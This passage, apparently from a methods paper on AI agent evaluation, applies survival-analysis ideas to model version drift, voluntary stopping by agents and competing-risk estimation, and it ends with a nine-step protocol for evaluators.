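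Unlike the genes of people in a cohort study, an agent's model may also change during follow-up. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes version drift, in which a provider changes the filters or default settings around the same model, from product drift, in which a different model runs under the old name. In both cases, the evaluator's requests look the same as before.

A model's measured behaviour can change a lot while its name stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a test of ChatGPT-5 that Kirgis and colleagues repeated two months later under the same model name. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an effect that averaged 1.18 across eight runs in May and was exactly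 zero in all eight runs in June, on a version of GPT-4o with a fixed date in its name. The paper attributes this to an unannounced update. A change in the format of the replies could also have broken the measurement and produced eight identical zeros, but either explanation would make a comparison between the two months invalid.

If an update arrives when every agent in a cohort is on its ninth task, its effect looks like an effect of experience. Staggering the starting dates would help, because the update would reach different agents at different tasks. Drift also affects repeated runs. Zhao shows that if an agent's success rate changes during the repeats, their results agree less than they should, which makes the hazard within a task appear to fall.

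### When the agent decides to stop

An agent can declare itself finished, whereas a patient doesn't usually choose when to have the outcome. These stops mean different things for different models. In the command-line tests by Li and colleagues, runs that Kimi K2.7 Code ended early had earned 51% of the available credit on average, against 11% for the older Kimi K2.6. Treating both models' stops as ordinary censoring would assume that, within each model, the stopped runs had the same prospects as the runs that continued.

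*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) suggests that an agent's own assessment of its progress won't be enough to correct for this. It found that agents searching for information rarely stopped when they judged the evidence useless. Giving Qwen3-8B permission to answer without evidence made it stop earlier regardless of what it had found, and agents that knew their budget tended to stop at the deadline. Stops unrelated to progress would be less of a problem for weighting, but an evaluator can't assume that other agents or tasks will show the same pattern.

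It is usually better to count a voluntary stop as an ending of its own. Bouke points to the Aalen-Johansen estimator, which gives the risk of each kind of ending when several compete. For each interval it multiplies the share of runs still going by the fraction of them that end in that way, and adds up the results. For crashes in the original 100-run log, this is

1 × 10/100 + 0.8 × 6/80 + 0.6 × 3/60 + 0.45 × 1/45 = 20%

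which is the correct figure, where treating finished runs as censored gave 23%.

### A protocol for evaluators

Researchers have tried several of these steps separately. The combination is a proposal.

1. Before launching anything, write down the trial: which runs are eligible, what behaviour or tool is under test, when follow-up starts and ends, and what counts as success. Say how crashes, timeouts, monitor stops and voluntary stops will count.
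2. Choose the main clock to suit the question, but log hours, working time, tokens and steps.
3. Repeat every task several times, and launch the groups side by side in random order. Fix the model version if possible, and rerun a few standard tasks each day to catch changes.
4. Keep a record of every launch, including partial logs from runs that crashed, with the time and cause of each ending.
5. Randomise the behaviour at launch if it can start there. If it comes later, randomise it at the decision or branch from a saved state.
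6. If randomisation is impossible, count a run as exposed only from the moment the behaviour begins. Compare runs of the same task, and adjust for what the agent had seen by then.
7. If a controller or monitor stops runs, let a random share of them continue where that is safe, and weight them by the known probability.
8. Test the analysis with an imaginary tool. Pick half of the runs still going at hour three at random, label them "users" and run the planned analysis. If it regularly finds a benefit over many random picks, the analysis is wrong.
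9. Report how many runs started, the risk of each kind of ending, and worst-case bounds for the lost runs. Calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole tasks, and keep all branches of a run together.
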